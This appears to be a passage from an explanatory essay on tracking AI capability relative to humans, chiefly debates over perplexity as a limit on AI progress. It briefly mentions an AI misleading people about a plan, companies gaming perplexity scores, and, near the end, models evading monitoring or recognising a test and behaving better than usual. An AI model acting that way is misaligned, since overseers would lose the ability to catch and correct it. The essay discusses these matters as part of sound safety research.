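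The number of results may be a bigger obstacle to understanding them than their difficulty. When students told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) about the refutation, he wrote that people were still struggling "to digest the previous courses". At a month per manuscript, a specialist would need about 60 years to work through the 722 manuscripts in the October release alone. Even if people could understand any paper an AI writes, they might still fall further behind each year.

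Mathematics also suits human understanding unusually well. A proof includes the reasons for its conclusion, readers can take as long as they need to study it, and a computer can check each step once someone has written the proof in a language such as Lean. A military plan, by contrast, may depend on thousands of uncertain judgments, and an AI that proposed the plan might have a reason to mislead.

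In this favourable domain, the gap between human specialists and the AI of 2026 is very different from the gap between chimpanzees and people, because specialists have simplified an AI's arguments and no chimpanzee has ever simplified a human's. To see whether this difference lasts, researchers could record how long people take after each new AI result to produce an explanation that others can apply to a new problem. A growing delay would show that the gap was widening long before people stopped understanding the results altogether.

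### Text prediction as a yardstick

A measure that scores each agent separately doesn't saturate when people lose every contest. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested tracking progress by one such measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", but don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

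A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

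In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) supports the proposal by arguing that most of an AI model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Researchers can also use perplexity to track the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, so an improvement of 0.02 that used to take 11 months now takes about seven weeks.

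Researchers can't use these scores to answer the chimpanzee question, because chimpanzees don't read and so have no score. Researchers could score people by asking them to assign probabilities to the next token, but this would only measure AI's lead at predicting text, which few people care about for its own sake. They would still have to find out how a difference in perplexity relates to winning contests or understanding plans.

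So far, nobody has been able to predict which capabilities a given score will bring. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects transformative capabilities to appear at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70 but admits he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a remark by Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. A forecast of AI's mathematical ability also went wrong within days. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, describes agreeing on 1 September that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem for a while. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved one.

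Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss, which is equivalent to log-perplexity, an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

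Loss can even rank models in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

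Companies could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having, especially alongside other limits.

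Differences between companies' models distort the average score per token even when nobody cheats. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total −log p of 1.4. If the word is one token for the first model and two for the second, their average scores per token are 1.4 and 0.7. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, provided both models are scored on the same text.

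Kaplan would supplement pretraining loss with other measures, including how well a finished model can evade monitoring. Evasion is a relational measure because it depends on who is monitoring the model and with what tools. Altman and Brockman also propose a relational condition, that their first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of measure. They could have a series of models attempt harmful actions in a safe test environment, ask the same reviewers to spot them, and plot the share caught against each model's perplexity and its capability after full training. If the share fell gradually, a company could estimate where reviewers would start to miss too much and set its limit before that point. This method would fail if the share dropped suddenly between two models with similar scores, or if a model recognised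 the test and behaved better than usual.
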